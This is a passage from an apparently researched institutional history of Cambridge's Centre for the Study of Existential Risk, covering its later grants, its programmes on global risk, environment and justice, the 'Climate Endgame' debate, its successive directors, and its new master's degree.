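Even the programme's best result does not show how much safer the world became. The 2017 horizon scan drew attention to adaptable vaccine platforms, which proved valuable in a pandemic. But the World Health Organization was already evaluating ideas for them in 2016, as Wintle and colleagues note in their references. They also give a general caution that an issue's appearance in a horizon scan does not mean the scan caused what happened next. To credit the programme with reducing risk, one would need to find somebody who acted differently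 because of the scan and work out how much that action mattered.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the same *Futures* issue, John Halstead asked whether research on geoengineering would raise or lower existential risk, and found plausible arguments on both sides. Published lists of ways to misuse biology or AI raise the same doubt, because they may help defenders prepare but may also give attackers ideas. The benefit to defenders seems more likely to outweigh the harm when the lists are as general as CSER's, but that is a judgement about how people will use them, which none of the papers or policy records measures.

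## Later grants, research programmes and directors

Despite the doubts about long-term impact, the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) funded CSER again. It awarded Cambridge $1,606,435 for A Science of Global Risk, which Martin Rees directed from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022. On its grant page, the foundation describes Managing Extreme Technological Risks as a successful "pilot project". The term is odd because the earlier programme cost over a million dollars more than its successor, although the first team had promised to start from only a preliminary model.

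### A Science of Global Risk

The new title dropped the word "technological", and with it the first programme's main boundary. The project covered pandemics and biodiversity loss as well as the malicious use of AI, on the grounds that such risks don't arise in isolation and somebody needs to study them together. It had three strands:

1. Build tools to forecast global risks and model the connections between them.
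2. Work with others on practical policy proposals for managing those risks.
3. Bring together a varied group of people in research, industry, government and civil society who would use the results.

The team promised academic papers, policy reports, two books and media work for the general public. Neither grant's description sets a numerical target for any other output.

According to CSER's page on the project, its aim was to "develop, implement and refine a model systematic approach" to global risks. This is close to the first aim of the 2015 grant, so CSER evidently did not think it had finished the model by 2018. The earlier hypothesis concerned the value of interdisciplinary work within one centre, while the new one was that a science of global risk has to be rigorous, open to diverse groups and able to produce proposals that fit the existing policy landscape. The new hypothesis is somewhat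 easier to check, because one can at least ask whether a government could adopt a given proposal.

In February 2020 CSER reported the first three appointments. Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games about volcanic risk in the Eastern Caribbean, started in January to study which ways of communicating global risk lead people to act. Catherine Richards, an engineer, started the same month as Rees's part-time research assistant. Clarissa Rios Rojas, a molecular biologist who had worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, was due in March to develop policy with the groups that would have to use it. The team of two postdocs and a part-time assistant was smaller than the first grant's, which had five postdocs.

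These posts are easier to connect to their funding than most of the earlier ones. In *Research Associate/Senior Research Associate In Communication and Outreach*, CSER advertised a post like Mani's with funding until 30 November 2022, the grant's final day.

Some of the works that CSER links to the project match the jobs closely. Mani and colleagues evaluated the crisis communications campaign during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent, and Rios Rojas and colleagues wrote a report on connecting science with policy in the governance of catastrophic risks. Luke Kemp and colleagues produced a horizon scan for global public health and a companion report for the World Health Organization (WHO) on technologies open to misuse. The WHO work is encouraging because it suggests that an outside body found a use for the method Kemp and others had applied to bioengineering. But the same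 page also lists a study of growing spirulina in Iceland and ten tips for overcoming language barriers in science. As with the first programme, a work's presence on the list doesn't prove that the grant paid for it.

### The 14-month gap and the five-year grant

The first TWCF grant ended on 30 September 2018, 14 months before the second began. Both lasted 36 months, but the second was 41 percent smaller, averaging about $535,000 a year compared with about $915,000 for the first. CSER may have asked for less the second time, since it had to build a research staff almost from nothing in 2015 and had another large grant by late 2019. The smaller amount therefore shouldn't be taken as a judgment on the first programme.

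TWCF and the other large grant each covered part of the gap. CSER named TWCF as the main funder of the post in responsible innovation that it advertised in August 2019. In October 2019 *EA Organization Updates* (2019), a digest of news from effective altruist organisations, mentioned CSER's "major five-year grant". In February 2020 CSER said it was recruiting up to three research associates and a senior research associate on a grant that ran to August 2024. A CSER advertisement from the same month offered funding until 31 July 2024, which matches that end date to within a day.

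Neither document names the funder, but it was very probably the Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge charity that supports research at the university. CSER had announced a five-year grant from the trust for 2019 to 2024, and no other known grant fits those dates. If the grant lasted exactly five years, it started around the beginning of August 2019 and covered the last four months of the gap, but not the first ten, from October 2018 to July 2019. Other funders were already paying several people who worked alongside the Templeton postdocs, and private benefactors had also given money, but CSER's reports do not show which donors paid which salaries in those ten months.

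The five-year grant seems to have been unusually flexible. CSER invited candidates from any relevant field, who could join existing work or start something new. Because the centre had relied on three-year project money, the grant was arguably more useful than its size alone suggests.

CSER also had a smaller, more specialised grant for a project called Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and their Associated Risks. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI with roughly the same range of abilities as humans, and the title suggests that the project would compare the forms such AI could take and the dangers of each. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo held the grant. They hired John Burden, who was finishing a doctorate at York and worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He was due to start in July 2020.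 When CSER announced the appointment, it did not name the funder or state the size of the grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given CSER over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, supplies much of the fund's money, so its support is weaker evidence of how outsiders rated the centre than a second grant from TWCF is.

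### Environmental risk

CSER's environmental programme overlapped with Managing Extreme Technological Risks rather than succeeding it. The 2016 conference had a day on environmental risks, and other funders were paying for a specialist in environmental tipping points during the first grant, so CSER's environmental research probably began in that period. By April 2019, the environment was one of CSER's four research areas. The programme's page, *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment*, also mentions a 2014 workshop at the Vatican that influenced the Pope's encyclical on climate change. But CSER had no postdoctoral researchers in 2014, so the workshop is better evidence of what its senior members cared about than of a research programme.

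Much of the programme is about tail risk, meaning outcomes that are unlikely but extremely bad. CSER cites the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who estimated that a medium-high emissions path would carry a 10 percent chance of eventual warming of 6°C and a 3 percent chance of 10°C. CSER calls these figures highly uncertain. In a panel discussion that CSER (2021) reported for its anniversary, Rees argued that such scenarios might be less than 5 percent likely but twenty times worse. On those numbers the tail could account for nearly as much expected harm as the likely outcome (0.05 × 20 = 1), which is a good reason to study it if the "twenty times" is roughly right.

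CSER studies tipping points in ecosystems, beyond which a gradual pressure causes a sudden collapse. It argues that a regional collapse could directly threaten hundreds of millions of lives, but accepts that both the likelihood and the social consequences are uncertain. It also examines proposals to reflect sunlight by injecting aerosols into the upper atmosphere. This might limit warming cheaply, but if the injections stopped suddenly, the suppressed warming could return rapidly in a "termination shock".

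The policy work focuses largely on the supply and financing of fossil fuels. Ellen Quigley worked on responsible investment with large asset owners, and Natalie Jones on fossil fuel production. A report Jones co-wrote set out options such as limits on new exploration and an end to production subsidies. CSER's researchers once thought their group was too small to add much to such a crowded field, and the centre credits this work with changing their minds. The change shows that they became more confident, but not necessarily that they had more influence on investors.

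### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

The best-known product of this line of research is "Climate Endgame: Exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios", which Luke Kemp and ten co-authors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They argued that careful risk management requires attention to the worst cases, that researchers had neglected these, and that there was enough reason for concern to justify a research agenda, but they did not predict that climate change would end civilisation. Their agenda had four questions: whether climate change could drive mass extinctions, how it could cause mass death and illness among people, how vulnerable societies are to chains of knock-on crises such as war and financial failure, and how to combine the answers with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

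Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar point on the anniversary panel the year before, saying that how climate change could kill everyone was the wrong question and that it was better to ask how it could make the world less safe by worsening other hazards and leaving people more exposed to them.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in a letter to the same journal that climate research already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions (*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, 2022). Kemp and colleagues replied that the catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

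The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Warming depends on how strongly the climate responds as well as on how much people emit, so very high warming remains possible even if the worst emissions scenarios are out of date. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie have a point about how researchers should weight those scenarios, but that is a reason to study extreme warming with better assumptions rather than to ignore it. The case for studying it would be weaker if researchers had neglected it less than Kemp and colleagues believed, which a review of the literature could test.

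### Global justice and catastrophic risk

CSER's programme on global justice probably became a distinct programme after the February 2020 report, which did not include it among the four research areas. CSER does not give a start date, and the works on the programme's page do not help to date it, because they include the article on representing future generations from the 2018 special issue of *Futures*.

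The programme's central argument is that inequality, corruption and discrimination help cause global risks and make people more vulnerable to them. CSER describes several ways this can happen. Industries can fund disinformation that delays action, as with climate science and ozone depletion. The people most exposed to a hazard often have the least say in managing it, and elites may design protections mainly for themselves. Poor states may also have to choose between cutting emissions and meeting their citizens' basic energy needs. Inequality also slows recovery after disasters.

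The argument about inequality matters most for existential risk when it concerns recovery. CSER cites more than a century of disaster studies as evidence that inequality slows recovery, but most of those disasters were local, and outsiders could send help. It is reasonable to expect the same effect after a global catastrophe, though nobody has observed a modern case.

CSER also draws on the history of European colonisation, which destroyed the Aztec and Inca civilisations and may have killed over 80 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Existential risk researchers usually place catastrophes on this scale in the future. CSER counts itself and Cambridge among the elite institutions whose privilege rests partly on the legacy of colonisation. The practical questions are who should help govern catastrophic risks and whether lenders such as multilateral development banks add to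 those risks.

The programme also fits Simon Beard and Phil Torres's recommendation, in their 2020 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, that researchers move away from a focus on hazards and learn from the study of disaster preparedness. The programme's weakness is that nearly any social problem could count as a driver of risk, and CSER has not said how researchers would rank these drivers.

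### The directors since 2019

CSER has changed its head four times since the first programme ended.

| Period | Head of CSER | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2019 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director |
| 2019 to 2021 | Catherine Rhodes | Executive Director |
| By December 2021 to July 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive Director, later Interim Director |
| July 2023 to winter 2024–25 | Matthew Connelly | Director |
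| From March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director |

The dates for 2019 and 2021 need some reconstruction. Rhodes had been an academic project manager for three years before becoming executive director in 2019, and held the post until 2021, according to CSER. Yet on 8 December 2021 CSER called Ó hÉigeartaigh "our Executive Director". Both can be true if Rhodes stepped down before December and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned. In its 2023 forum post about the next director, CSER called Ó hÉigeartaigh the interim director, which supports this reading. The first handover may have been gradual, because a commenter under the July 2019 edition of *EA Organization Updates* (2019) claimed to be a "co-director of CSER". (The anniversary itself is no guide to dates. CSER counted its ten years from the taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, not from its founding in 2012.)

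Ó hÉigeartaigh had been moving towards AI research for some time, as the grant on artificial general intelligence shows, and in 2023 planned to stay at CSER and concentrate on AI governance and safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility team, which looks for neglected AI risk scenarios and develops foresight methods, according to CSER's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*. A CSER staff list from Connelly's time places Ó hÉigeartaigh among the centre's alumni, while the Centre for Science and Policy lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as a research affiliate. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore formally left the centre's staff within about two years of the handover.

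CSER (2023) announced on 15 May 2023 that Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over as director that July. Connelly had run a research programme on planetary threats, led a project that used data science to study state secrecy, and written *Fatal Misconception* (2008), a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion".

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, helped fund the appointment. Its *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a recommended grant of $1,000,000 and states that the institute's support had let CSER fund the directorship for five years. Connelly stayed for about eighteen months before returning to Columbia as Vice Dean for AI Initiatives. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) then offered the job for only one year from January 2025, with secondment or part-time work possible. Neither CSER nor the institute has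 publicly explained why five years of funding was followed by a one-year post. The money may have been specific to Connelly, or CSER may have wanted time to make a case to the university, since it said that a permanent post depended on the success of its new master's degree.

Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who was already a CSER research affiliate, arrived in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's early profile, *Sonja Amadae*, also lists the title "Professor of International and Global History". That was Connelly's field, not Amadae's, and the Institute's later *Professor S. M. Amadae* omits the title, so it was probably left over from the previous director's entry. Amadae was still in post in May 2026, after the initial year had ended.

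### The centre in 2026

CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023. The institute also includes the Centre for Human-inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which both work on AI.

The biggest change is that CSER now teaches. In 2024 it sought two assistant professors on four-year contracts to lead a master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which was due to admit its first students in October 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor* (2024) describes the course as the world's first full-time postgraduate degree in existential risk studies. In December 2025 the university's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) advertised another assistant professorship, to start by September 2026. Applications for the MPhil's October 2027 intake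 close on 8 December 2026. The university also offers a PhD in the subject.

MPhil students learn to apply the field's methods and to recognise what the University of Cambridge calls "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". The degree's contribution to building a community is easier to measure than that of conferences, because one can count the graduates and see where they work. The degree also gives the university a reason, independent of the next grant, to keep the centre.

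The research still relies on outside money, though only some of the current funding is publicly known. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a CSER post on Evidence Exchange, a programme to help civil servants and other public servants find research and training. UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, pays for the programme to improve links between research and policy in general, not specifically for existential risk. The university also asks for private donations on its page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

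CSER's interests remain broad. The themes of its 2026 conference included climate breakdown, AI and health security, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from Cambridge's data science centre. Amadae's recent work is on nuclear war. In May 2026 CSER and the University of Helsinki launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes them as a response to a possible new arms race. In 2015 the applicants for the first Templeton grant had treated nuclear war as a familiar risk and concentrated on newer technologies. Amadae argues that nuclear war needs to be taught again because a generation of arms control experts has died and the danger is growing.
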